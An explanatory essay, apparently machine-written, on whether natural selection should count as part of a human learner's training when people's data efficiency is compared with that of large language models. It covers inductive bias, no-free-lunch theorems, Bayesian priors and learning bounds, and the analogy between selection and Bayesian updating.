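# Inductive Bias and Evolutionary Priors: Does Evolution Count as Part of a Learner's Training?

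## The data gap between people and models, and the objection from evolution

By adulthood a person has heard and read something like 200 million words. A large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trains on tens of trillions. Both numbers are rough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, reached the human one by assuming 2,000 words an hour (about 210 million over eighteen years of sixteen-hour days). Some developers publish a figure for their models, counted in tokens, the units of text a model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than words. *DeepSeek-V4*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2026), reports 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its two new models. That is about 165,000 times the human figure. Patel puts the difference at close to a million-fold, which fits only the top of the range he gives, models trained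 on hundreds of trillions of tokens.

Researchers who study how children learn language give similar estimates. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put the gap at four or five orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. A model trained on thirty-three trillion tokens has learned a good deal that no eighteen-year-old has, from tax law to Java, so the raw ratio of their data compares different amounts of learning. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) partly avoids this problem by tracking a single skill, word learning, as the data grow. Children learned more from each additional unit of language than from the one before. Language models did not,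 even when they were trained on speech addressed to children. People and models therefore seem to differ in how their learning progresses as well as in how much data they need in total, though the result doesn't explain why children become more efficient.

Evolution is a popular candidate explanation for the gap, and it also underlies a common objection to the whole comparison. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the brain a baby is born with, whereas a language model starts as random numbers and has to get everything from its data. On this view, a count that begins at birth leaves out most of the person's training, and if evolution is included, the model may not look wasteful at all.

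### How a model learns

Whether that is fair depends partly on what happens to the trillions of tokens. A neural network is a large collection of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number, called a weight or parameter. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion of these numbers, and they store whatever the network has learned.

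At the outset, software fills in the weights at random. Then a loop begins. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A formula turns the result into an error, L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really did come next. If p was 0.01, the error is 4.6; if p was 0.5, the error is 0.7. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every single weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

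new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂(weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. One step achieves almost nothing, which is partly why the loop has to run for so long.

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest, and all of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens belong to it. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. DeepSeek made a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding. It trained each specialist first on worked examples from the field and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and its weights are adjusted according to each answer's score. DeepSeek then trained one model to imitate all the specialists.

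A trained model can also learn without any change to its weights. If a user types three lines of an invented notation and asks for a fourth, the model will often write a correct one. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its data are whatever the user put in the input.

One could therefore start counting a model's data at any of at least three points: before pretraining, after it, or at the start of a conversation. The learner's condition at the chosen point is its starting state. The same network that needed trillions of tokens from its random starting state may need only one example from its pretrained starting state. One can likewise count a learner driver's data from the first lesson or from birth, and under the objection from evolution, the count would start even earlier.

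### The objection between 2016 and 2026

The objection is older than today's language models. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that people need far less practice than neural networks at tasks such as playing video games, learning handwritten characters and playing Go. They estimated that the Go champion Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his life, while the program AlphaGo had in effect learned from 100 million or more. Other researchers told them that such comparisons mean little, because people come to any new task with years of other experience. Some advocates of neural networks also counted evolution as prior training, or in Lake and colleagues' words, "a truly immense 'pretraining' phase".

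Lake and colleagues agree that people have a much richer starting point, and reply that this was their point all along. Infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid, and already treat other people as having goals. They call this "start-up software" and think that fast learning depends on it. They do not take a position on how much of it comes from the genes and how much from the first months of life.

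They resist the idea that enough training would let a network make up the difference. They describe evolution as a slow, massively parallel search that alters the structure of brains and runs into innumerable dead ends. Backpropagation alters only the weights inside a structure that researchers have chosen beforehand, so it may never produce the same result, however much data the network gets. They propose instead building infant-like knowledge, or at least a strong bias towards it, into the system from the start.

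Part of this is now out of date. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretraining can itself give a network the ability to infer a rule from a few examples and to recombine familiar parts, which researchers had assumed required explicit, built-in symbols. No one had to build in an infant's knowledge of physics by hand. But this pretraining took trillions of words, so it did not narrow the data gap between people and models. If anything, it made the objection from evolution more attractive, because there was now a real example of a huge phase of learning that produced a quick learner.

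*Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) had already made the same point, starting from how networks are trained. Networks usually start training from random weights, while genes fix a large part of the brain's connections and limit what an animal can learn. Training a network from scratch may therefore be more like simulating evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. Hernandez-Garcia asks whether, if so, it is fair to say that people learn from a few examples.

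That question is a good one for anyone who compares a network's whole training with an afternoon of an adult's learning, but it has less force against the comparison of 200 million words with 33 trillion tokens. An adult who learns a concept draws on both evolution and childhood. Hernandez-Garcia stresses childhood too, arguing that machine-learning researchers often underestimate how much infants see and how much their parents correct them. But the 200 million words already include the words heard in childhood. They leave out evolution and everything a child sees and touches, and evolution has to account for a very large gap.

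By 2026 heads of AI companies were using a version of the argument. In a February interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel raised the data problem with Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei agreed that the difference is real and called it a genuine puzzle. He suggested that pretraining sits somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and that in-context learning sits between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Patel challenged this, asking why companies still build special training environments to teach models to use one office program after another if pretraining is like evolution and produces a fast learner. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said the aim is to get models to generalise, as broad pretraining data had done, rather than to teach them every possible skill.

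In his June 2026 essay, Patel rejects the objection almost entirely. He argues that the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained model's weights, and that evolution would not explain why a model still needs so much data for each new skill after pretraining. He allows that evolution probably found good settings and goals for the brain's learning, but denies that it did the learning itself.

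At about the same time, Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, accepted a good part of what Patel rejects. The most shocking ratios, Knoche writes on the forum LessWrong, compare a person who has already been through evolution and years of learning with a network that starts from random weights. In Knoche's view, a teenager's thirty hours of learning to drive are fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining. (Those two decades are the teenager's own life, so the example supports counting from birth but is little help in deciding whether to count evolution too.) Yet Knoche does not accept "evolution" as a full answer, since it "just relocates the question". Whatever evolution contributes has to fit into about 3 billion base pairs of DNA, only a fraction of which concerns the brain, and anyone who invokes evolution still has to explain what specific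 job that contribution does.

### What turns on the answer

If the data gap remains after every fair correction, the brain probably learns in a way that today's algorithms do not, and we have yet to discover how. But if the gap comes from leaving out most of the person's training, it is no evidence that the algorithms lack something, and existing methods might be about as good as the brain's once they have a comparable start.

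Writers draw different forecasts from this gap. According to Knoche, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sees it as a sign that much better algorithms are waiting to be found. Knoche cites Byrnes's guess that a human-level system could run, and even train, on "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a games computer. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks human-level AI is not near, since nobody knows how to close the gap. Knoche thinks neither conclusion follows, because most of the gap disappears on close examination and most ways of closing the rest would require more computation. Patel thinks people are on a different scaling curve, meaning that the relation between data and performance differs in kind from that of current models and that making the models bigger would not close the gap.

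In a reply under Knoche's post, Byrnes said that his estimate rests mainly on how much computing the brain seems to do, and only a little on data. He agreed that comparing thirty hours of driving with Waymo's years is unfair. In the fairer comparison he proposed, a general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get thirty hours in a real car. He said that no currently known algorithm would be able to drive after that. If one could, he argued, somebody would already have done it, because it would be far easier than what the car companies have been doing.

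This argument is stronger than the raw ratio because it holds the lifetime's experience fixed, but it doesn't hold the starting state fixed. The teenager still has an inherited brain and the algorithm still begins with random weights, so a defender of the evolutionary objection can raise it again. Knoche agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but he also blamed the small computers that fit into cars. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment.

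The data gap may be a less pressing problem for companies. Amodei guesses that the puzzle won't matter, and Patel concedes that a company can afford a wasteful training run if it spreads the cost over billions of uses. That is a reason to tolerate the gap, but it doesn't answer the scientific question.

### Three questions about a starting state

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions that one can ask about any starting state.

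To find out how well a learner learns from data, one fixes its starting state, supplies the data and measures the result. How the learner reached that state makes no difference. Suppose an engineer typed in by hand exactly the weights that DeepSeek's pretraining produced. Given the same further data and learning procedure, the typed-in network and the pretrained one would learn equally fast, because they would be the same network.

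*What did it take to produce?* The answer depends on the history, because one network took 33 trillion tokens and the other took an improbable feat of typing. Each learner need not repeat the whole process. A company can pretrain a model once and copy the weights as often as it likes, and everyone now alive shares most of the same evolutionary past. Knoche's claim that evolution did not arrive at human drives for free is about what it took to produce them, and it would hold even if newborns turned out to know very little.

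*What explains it?* This question is about which feature of the starting state makes learning fast or slow, and how that feature got there. For a baby, it might be the wiring, the rule by which connections change, what the brain finds rewarding, or something closer to knowledge. Patel's argument from the size of the genome addresses this question. The genome's size limits what evolution can have stored in it, but the argument leaves open how much selection was needed to store it and how quickly a baby learns as a result.

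Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A long search may produce something short, such as a good learning rule, and a short learning rule may greatly affect how much data a child needs. Lake and colleagues could say that people start out richer than neural networks without deciding how much of the difference comes from the genes.

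## Inductive bias and the point where counting starts

Lake and colleagues wanted to give machines a strong bias towards the things infants know. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples seen. In machine learning, this is usually called inductive bias, and it doesn't imply unfairness. Induction is the step from observed cases to unobserved ones.

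Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote Mitchell's definition and give a toy example in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. A learner has to work out which blocks will stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which stays, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. The rule could be that cubes are stable and spheres aren't, or that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones aren't. Both rules fit everything seen so far, but they make different predictions about a small blue sphere.

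More data would not give a learner with no bias any reason to guess that an unseen kind of block is stable rather than unstable. Suppose size, colour and shape can each take two values, so that there are eight kinds of block. If the learner has seen two kinds, there are 2^6 = 64 ways of labelling the other six as stable or unstable, and all 64 fit the data. The small blue sphere, one of the six, is stable in 32 of them and unstable in the other 32. As the learner sees more kinds, the split stays even for each one it hasn't seen, including when only one is left.

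Nobody looking at the two blocks feels undecided, because everyone knows that round things roll, but that knowledge didn't come from the two examples. Riddle (1998), in course notes on concept learning, defines a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assertions, roughly the premises one must add to the data for the learner's guesses to follow logically. Here, the premise "only shape matters" is enough for the two examples to settle the answer for all eight kinds of block.

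Language poses the same problem on a larger scale, as Chemla and Nefdt (2024) point out in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*. A child or a model encounters a limited set of sentences and has to guess which others belong to the language. Without some specialisation, they argue, a learner could at best reproduce what it had already heard.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave this idea its best-known mathematical form, one of the results called the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with a learner who guesses on each of three mornings whether its oatmeal breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings turned out. There are 2^3 = 8 possible histories and 2^7 = 128 possible strategies, because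 a strategy consists of seven guesses: one for the first morning, two for the second (one for each possible outcome of the first) and four for the third.

Each of the 128 strategies guesses right every time in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and guesses wrong every time in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every strategy is wrong half the time, so "same as yesterday" does no better than "the opposite of yesterday".

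The theorem concerns only cases that the learner has not yet seen. Wolpert showed that it holds when each guess is scored as right or wrong, but not for some other scores, such as squared error. Under squared error, a learner that gives a probability of one half every morning has an error of 0.25 a day, while one that always gives a probability of zero or one averages 0.5.

The tie arises because all eight histories get equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that equal weights amount to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Nothing can be learned in such a world, so every strategy ties. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that nobody should read the theorems as a claim that the world is like that. He treats the uniform average as a tool for proving other things. But he adds that knowing the real world is not uniform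 isn't enough, because it doesn't show which algorithm works best in the real world.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has to justify equal weights, and they keep a weaker claim that doesn't depend on those weights. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is enough to show that a child who learns a language from relatively little data must have a bias that suits the task, but not whether the bias came from natural selection or from the child's first year of life.

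It also leaves open how specialised the bias has to be. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that a single broad preference for simplicity provides much of the bias a learner needs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Real datasets compress well, whereas the chance that a random string has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in a million.

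Neural networks also seem to prefer patterns that have short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalised well, although the rearranged data had no spatial structure to exploit. The researchers also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, favours number sequences that a short formula can generate, and that language models with random weights do too.

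This last finding means that a network with random weights already favours some continuations over others. That matters for the objection from evolution, which is usually made as if the model started from nothing. But the finding doesn't show that this bias resembles a baby's, or that it helps much in learning English. The number sequences came from very simple artificial languages, and a mild bias towards short formulas is very different from an expectation that sentences have subjects.

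### Moving the line between prior and evidence

Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend treating a typical learning algorithm as having two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions. Algorithms can then be better or worse relative to the same assumptions, even though, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also argues, no set of assumptions has an absolute justification. This fits the first of the three questions about starting states rather well, since it lets us rate a learning rule while holding the starting point fixed.

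Bayesian learning is the clearest case, because there the assumptions take the form of a probability distribution. A prior, P(h), gives the probability of each hypothesis h before the learner sees the data. The likelihood, P(D|h), is how probable the data D would be if h were true. Multiplying them gives the posterior, the probability of h in the light of the data:

P(h|D) ∝ P(h) × P(D|h)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one multiplies for every hypothesis and then rescales so that the results add up to one.

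Now divide the data into E, which the learner's ancestors met, and L, which the learner meets in its own lifetime. Then

P(h|E,L) ∝ P(h) × P(E|h) × P(L|h)

One can bracket this product in either of two ways. Someone who counts from the ancestors takes P(h) as the prior and both E and L as evidence. Someone who counts from birth takes [P(h) × P(E|h)], rescaled, as the prior and only L as evidence. The final posterior is identical. (Written like this, the formula assumes that E gives no further information about L once h is known. Without that assumption the last factor becomes P(L|E,h), and the argument still goes through.)

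"Prior" is therefore a relative term. The distribution a child has at birth is a prior with respect to childhood and may be a posterior with respect to something earlier. The claim that babies have strong priors is about their state at birth, so both sides of the dispute over evolution can accept it. Whether natural selection does anything that should be written as P(E|h) is a separate question. The algebra can't settle it, because E could equally stand for a toddler's first two years or a network's pretraining.

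The equality holds only if the earlier stage passes on its whole posterior. Suppose that after E, three hypotheses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the lifetime data favour B over each of the others by ten to one. A learner that received all three numbers ends up 87% confident of B. A learner that received only "it's A" can never reach B, whatever data it sees. One that received "it isn't C", and split its belief evenly between A and B, ends up 91% confident of B, so the damage depends on what the summary leaves out. If the genome is a summary of the ancestral past at all, it is a very lossy one.

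The same relation holds for code lengths. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of each probability turns the product into a sum of bits:

bits(h|E,L) = bits(h) + bits(E|h) + bits(L|h) + a constant that is the same for every h

A probability of 1/8 becomes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of eight equally likely options. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, treats the logarithm of 1/P(h) as the "description length" of h. The terms for E and L are the lengths of the data in a code designed around h, and they get shorter as h predicts the data better. The error that developers minimise in a language model, −ln p for each token, is this same quantity in different units. Starting the count at birth moves the bits for E from the data into the hypothesis's description without changing the total. If the summary passed on at birth is lossy,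 the learner has to get the missing bits from L.

### Twenty bits, fifteen of them inherited

Suppose the truth is a string of 20 binary digits. There are 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million, all equally probable at first. Each observation reveals one new digit and so rules out half of the remaining hypotheses. A learner that starts with none of the digits needs 20 observations.

If the ancestors discover fifteen of the digits and pass them on, only 2^5 = 32 hypotheses remain. The true one then has a probability of 2^−5 instead of 2^−20, and five observations are enough to identify it. Both learners follow the same rule of eliminating every hypothesis that conflicts with the latest observation, but the second seems four times as data-efficient if we count only the observations made since birth.

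Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. This learner needs five observations from its actual starting state. Producing the knowledge took at least 20 observations, and possibly many more, since the ancestors in the example need not have been efficient.

The less inheritance leaves to be learned, the more efficient a learner can look. Inheriting nineteen digits would make the second learner look twenty times as efficient. To produce a ratio of 165,000, the ratio of DeepSeek's tokens to a person's words, the ancestors would have to supply all but one bit in every 165,000. This assumes that both learners have the same things to learn and learn as much from each observation, which is hardly true of children and language models. Still, it gives some idea of how much knowledge would have to be inherited if nothing else differed.

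Real examples seldom deliver exactly one fresh bit each, so learning theorists instead ask how many examples a hypothesis must fit before one can trust it on new ones. Langford's (2005) *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* begins with a single rule chosen in advance. If the rule is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it gets m independent examples right is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep that chance at or below a small number δ, m ≥ (ln 1/δ)/ε examples are enough.

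A learner, however, picks its rule after seeing the data, and with a million rules to choose from, one of them may well fit by accident. The remedy is to divide the allowance δ among the hypotheses beforehand and give each one a share of δ × P(h). The shares add up to no more than δ. Putting δ × P(h) in place of δ gives a bound for any learner whose hypothesis is consistent with all its data:

m ≥ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / ε

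Let ε and δ both be 0.05, so that with 95% confidence the learner's error rate is at most 5%. The bound is about 337 examples when P(h) = 2^−20 and about 129 when P(h) = 2^−5, so each inherited bit reduces the bound by about fourteen examples. This is a 2.6-fold improvement, smaller than the earlier fourfold one, because some examples are needed to guard against an unlucky sample (the ln 1/δ term), and inheritance does not reduce that number.

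When the data are noisy and no hypothesis fits all of them, McAllester's version of the bound applies. A hypothesis's true error exceeds its error on the sample by at most √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/2m]. Keeping that excess to at most 0.05 takes about 3,370 examples with the weaker prior and 1,290 with the stronger one. Both numbers are ten times what they were before, so their ratio is the same.

These figures are all guarantees, so a particular learner may need fewer examples. They also assume that the examples come independently from one fixed source, which isn't true of a child's experiences. But as McAllester stresses, the guarantee doesn't require the prior to be true. A misleading inherited prior only increases the number of examples needed for the guarantee. If the learner's ancestors had lived in a world so different that the inherited prior lowered the probability of the right hypothesis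 to 2^−40, the bound in the noiseless case would rise to about 614 examples.

The guarantee does require P(h) to be fixed before the m examples arrive, so a learner can't use examples to shape its prior and then count them again toward m. For the same reason, if we count ancestral experience as part of the baby's prior, we can't also count it as part of the baby's data.

### Biases that are not preferences

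So far bias has meant a preference among hypotheses. Gordon and desJardins use the word more broadly, for anything that influences which hypotheses a learner forms. Representational bias determines which hypotheses the learner can express, and procedural bias determines the order in which it searches through them. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) observed that a learner cannot acquire a concept that its language cannot describe. For example, a block-sorter that registers only size and colour cannot learn the concept of a sphere.

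In a neural network, some of the inductive bias comes from the architecture, the pattern of connections between units. Chemla and Nefdt cite a comparison of several architectures trained on the same examples, which fitted both a rule about nested structure and a rule about linear order. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, seemed to learn the nested rule, while convolutional networks, a design that came from image recognition, learned the linear one. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also matters because it affects which of many equally good solutions training reaches. Memory matters too, because a learner can't compare a new example with one it no longer has.

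Learners also differ in how much control they have over what they observe, and the twenty digits show how much that can matter. Suppose that each observation reveals a digit at random, with repeats. Seeing all twenty takes about 72 observations on average. A learner that has inherited fifteen digits still needs about 46, because most observations show it digits it already knows. But a learner that inherits nothing and can choose which digit to look at next needs only 20. In this example, being able to choose saves more observations than inheriting fifteen digits. A toddler who turns a toy over to see what is underneath has some of that freedom, while a language model in pretraining doesn't choose which text it sees next.

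For a learner that only watches and predicts, we can, in a formal sense, translate all of this back into a prior and so keep the simple formula. Suppose a strategy for the oatmeal gives a probability of "tasty" after each possible past. Multiplying its probabilities along a history gives the probability of that whole history. The eight results add up to one, so they form a prior over histories. Updating this prior by Bayes's rule reproduces the strategy's predictions exactly.

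The trick works for foolish strategies as well as sensible ones, which suggests that it doesn't explain much. Often the resulting prior only restates the rule. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several algorithms on held-back data and keeps the one that does best. Hardly any scientist would give it up, so scientists must in effect favour some prior over the problems they expect to meet. Wolpert concedes that this prior is "quite difficult to express mathematically".

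Translating an inductive bias into a prior may also change what the learner is taken to assume about the world. When the hypotheses are about something constant and the examples are independent, Bayesian updating gives the same answer whatever order the examples arrive in, but training a network generally doesn't. For example, an estimate that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new observation ends at 0.25 after observing 1 and then 0, but at 0.5 after observing 0 and then 1. No prior about a constant quantity would produce this difference, though a prior about a drifting quantity could, because recent observations would then deserve more weight. Using that prior means treating the learner as if it assumed the quantity drifts.

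A learner's choice of observations cannot be translated into a prior. A prior assigns probabilities to answers, but deciding which question is more worth asking also requires a goal. The learners that needed 72 and 20 observations had exactly the same prior. Limits on computation are similar, since two learners may share a prior but differ in whether they have time to find the hypothesis it favours.

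Even for a learner that only observes, how much it learns from each example is separate from where it starts. In one part of McAllester's analysis, the weight on each hypothesis h is proportional to P(h) × e^(−β × error), where P(h) is the starting weight and β determines how heavily mistakes on the sample count against h. Two learners with the same P(h) for every hypothesis can therefore learn at different speeds if they differ in β.

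Suppose a rival hypothesis starts out favoured over the right one by odds of 2^20 to 1, and each observation favours the right one by two to one. Bayesian updating reaches even odds after 20 observations. A learner that gives each observation only a quarter of its proper weight, multiplying the odds by 2^(1/4) instead of 2, needs 80. The better updating rule gives a fourfold advantage, the same as fifteen inherited bits gave earlier.

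Counting data from birth can't distinguish these two explanations, but testing the learners on an unfamiliar task could. If they were given twenty new digits that the ancestors knew nothing about, the learner relying on inherited knowledge would again need 20 observations, while the one with the better rule would still need fewer. Much of the argument between Patel and his opponents is about which of these learners people resemble.

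### Is the data gap a matter of bias?

Griffiths and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that data inefficiency "ultimately reflects inductive biases", and that language models' need for so much text is evidence that they lack the biases people have. They put a human learner's language data at between 10 million and 100 million words, less than Patel's 200 million, and note that models trained on an amount within their range are less impressive.

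They illustrate the idea with a puzzle. Told that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string and asked for another, one learner might offer "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. Another might offer "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original. Both answers fit the single example. A learner whose bias happens to match the puzzle-setter's will need very few examples, while others may need a great many.

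The strength of the claim depends on what "bias" means. In the broad sense, bias is whatever makes one learner do better than another on the same data, so the claim is close to true by definition. In the narrow sense, bias means preferences among hypotheses, and the claim is a substantial one that could be false. Models might share many of our preferences and still need more text because their training extracts less from each sentence. The amount of text they use can't by itself show whether the gap comes from different preferences or less efficient training.

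Griffiths and colleagues also argue that a pretrained network can have entirely different biases from the same network before training, which is true in either sense. Networks trained from scratch often rely on shallow shortcuts where pretrained ones can infer a rule. Researchers have also given networks particular Bayesian priors by training them on many tasks. A language model's inductive bias therefore depends on which point in its history we consider. Before pretraining, DeepSeek's larger model had the biases of its architecture and optimiser, and perhaps a weak bias towards simplicity. Afterwards it also had whatever its weights could retain from 33 trillion tokens, and everything retained is part of its prior for the next conversation. In the headline comparison with a person's 200 million words, however, all those tokens count as data, while whatever the person inherited counts as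 part of the prior.

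## Whether natural selection belongs to an individual's training

Anyone who wants to move a person's inheritance from the prior to the data has to show that evolution trained the person. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Natural selection is a learning process.
2. The individual keeps what that process learned.
3. An individual's training includes every learning process whose results it keeps.

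It follows that evolution is part of a person's training. Those who call evolution a kind of pretraining need something like this argument, though few of them spell it out. Mathematicians and biologists have written much about the first premise. The third premise gets much less attention, though most of the disagreement depends on it.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

*Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) defines a learning system as one that improves its performance at some task with experience. A population of insects that farmers spray every summer seems to fit this definition. After enough generations, most of the insects survive the spray because of its effect on earlier generations.

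Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed a closer connection. The replicator equation is a standard model of selection in a large population:

x_i′ = x_i f_i / f̄

Here x_i is type i's share of the population, and x_i′ is its share in the next generation. The type's fitness, f_i, is the average number of offspring per member, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population.

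Suppose 10% of a population carries a variant with twice the fitness of the rest. If we set the fitness of non-carriers to 1, the average fitness is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, and the carriers' share rises to 0.1 × 2 / 1.1, or about 18%, in the next generation. Now suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis a probability of 10%, then observes something that is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it's false. Bayes's rule uses the same calculation to raise the probability to about 18%. A type's share corresponds to the prior, its fitness to the likelihood, and its new share to the posterior. Dividing by the average fitness makes the new shares add up to 1. If the advantage lasts, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles every generation, and after four generations carriers make up 64% of the population.

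Harper extends the comparison between natural selection and Bayesian learning. Some populations have a stable mix of types, to which they return after a small disturbance. When a population is near that mix, an information-theoretic measure of its distance from the mix shrinks with every generation, much as a Bayesian learner's beliefs approach the truth.

In both papers, however, Bayes's rule is a special case of the replicator equation, which also allows a type's fitness to depend on the rest of the population. For example, a left-handed fighter may win only because opponents rarely meet one, but a hypothesis doesn't become more probable by being unpopular.

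Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the equation also describes proportional growth in general, not just selection, once the amounts are expressed as shares of a total. If one savings account pays 5% and another pays 1%, their shares of the owner's money follow the equation exactly, but neither account is learning anything. A matching formula is therefore not enough to establish Premise 1.

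The formula also doesn't explain where variants come from. A type whose share is zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero can never recover. Mutation can introduce a missing type, but then the update no longer has the form of Bayes's rule. If 1% of each type's offspring in the example mutate into the other type, mutation raises the carriers' share from 18.2% after selection to 18.8%, because there are more non-carriers to mutate.

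In *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, Akyıldız (2017) matched mutation to a step that Bayesian learners take when they think the truth may change over time. Before each new observation, they shift a little belief from every hypothesis to the others. *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) builds on the same correspondence. Selection with mutation then looks like Bayesian learning about a changing world, although mutations aren't predictions about how the world will change.

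Iacovacci would rather drop the learning analogy and treat each mutation as a small experiment. The mutant offspring is the treated subject. Its parent, which has the same genes apart from the mutation, is the control, and the difference in their fitness is the mutation's causal effect. Selection keeps the mutations that do no harm. In this model the change in average fitness splits exactly into two parts:

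Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄ + E[f × τ]/f̄

The first part comes from selection and grows with Var(f), the variance of fitness in the population. The second comes from mutation. For each type, τ is the combined effect on fitness of the mutations that can arise in it, weighted by how often they occur, and E means the average over the population. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.1 to about 1.188, of which selection contributes 0.082 and mutation 0.006. (Mutation helps here only because most of the population has the worse variant and can only improve.)

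Iacovacci offers this as an alternative to learning. But if an engineer tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, most people would call that learning by trial and error. The experiment picture therefore seems to count only against the idea that evolution is specifically Bayesian. The proof also assumes organisms that have one set of genes and reproduce asexually in an unchanging environment, which excludes all our recent ancestors.

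### How a lineage could learn a pattern

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, think that connecting evolution with learning theory might solve several puzzles in biology, including how organisms come to vary in ways that help their descendants adapt. Watson's earlier paper with Mills describes the mechanism in more detail. Simple selection improves a solution directly, as when necks get longer, while a learning process improves a model of what good solutions have in common. The model can then produce new solutions.

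In an embryo, genes switch one another on and off through a regulatory network. Suppose the best leg length keeps changing over the generations, but animals always do better if their front and hind legs match. Mutations that link the growth of the two pairs will tend to spread, because linked legs stay matched when their length changes. If the animals later need longer legs than any ancestor had, a single mutation can lengthen all four, because the network has in effect stored the correlation between front and hind legs.

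The evolutionary biologist Frank (2026; not the Frank who estimated the data gap) makes a similar distinction in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*. One nervous system might recognise the exact outline of a rattlesnake, while another recognises snakes in general. *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (World Economic Forum, 2016) makes a bolder claim, that the evolution of gene networks has the same learning capabilities as neural networks. This claim is about the kind of learning, not its speed, and selection takes only one step per generation.

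Some of this learning may not need selection. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) describes networks whose connections give way slightly under stress. According to the paper, occasional disturbances reorganise such a network in the same way as associative learning, and gene networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems all meet the basic conditions for this. If the mechanism matters in real organisms, natural selection would be only part of what evolution contributes.

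If learning just means improving with experience, premise 1 looks fairly safe. But the improvement occurs in a lineage or a population, and the argument's conclusion is about a person.

### Populations, offspring and slopes

When natural selection is matched to Bayes's rule, the population is the learner, its spread of types is the posterior, and each organism corresponds to a single hypothesis. An insect that survives an insecticide already had the genes to resist it and did not learn to, like a hypothesis that happened to fit the evidence. When two insects mate, their offspring gets only a sample of the population's genes. A person likewise inherits at best one draw from the posterior, whereas a Bayesian would pass on the full product P(h) × P(E|h).

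Fitness also differs from accuracy. A hypothesis has a high likelihood if it predicted the evidence well, whereas a type has high fitness if it left many offspring, which thick fur can help it do without representing anything. Iacovacci complains that the Bayesian analogy also ignores chance. A population can lose a beneficial variant by accident, and Bayes's rule has no equivalent of this. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a new variant that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of ever taking over, because it usually dies out while it's still rare.

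Another difference is that backpropagation calculates the slope of the error for every weight, whereas nothing in nature calculates how many more offspring an animal would have had if one of its genes had been slightly different. The results can still be similar. Watson and colleagues note that changing a network's connections at random, one at a time, and keeping the changes that help moves each connection in the same direction as a rule that calculates the error would.

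Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, derives a similar result for lineages:

new average genotype = old average genotype + σ² × ∇log F + noise

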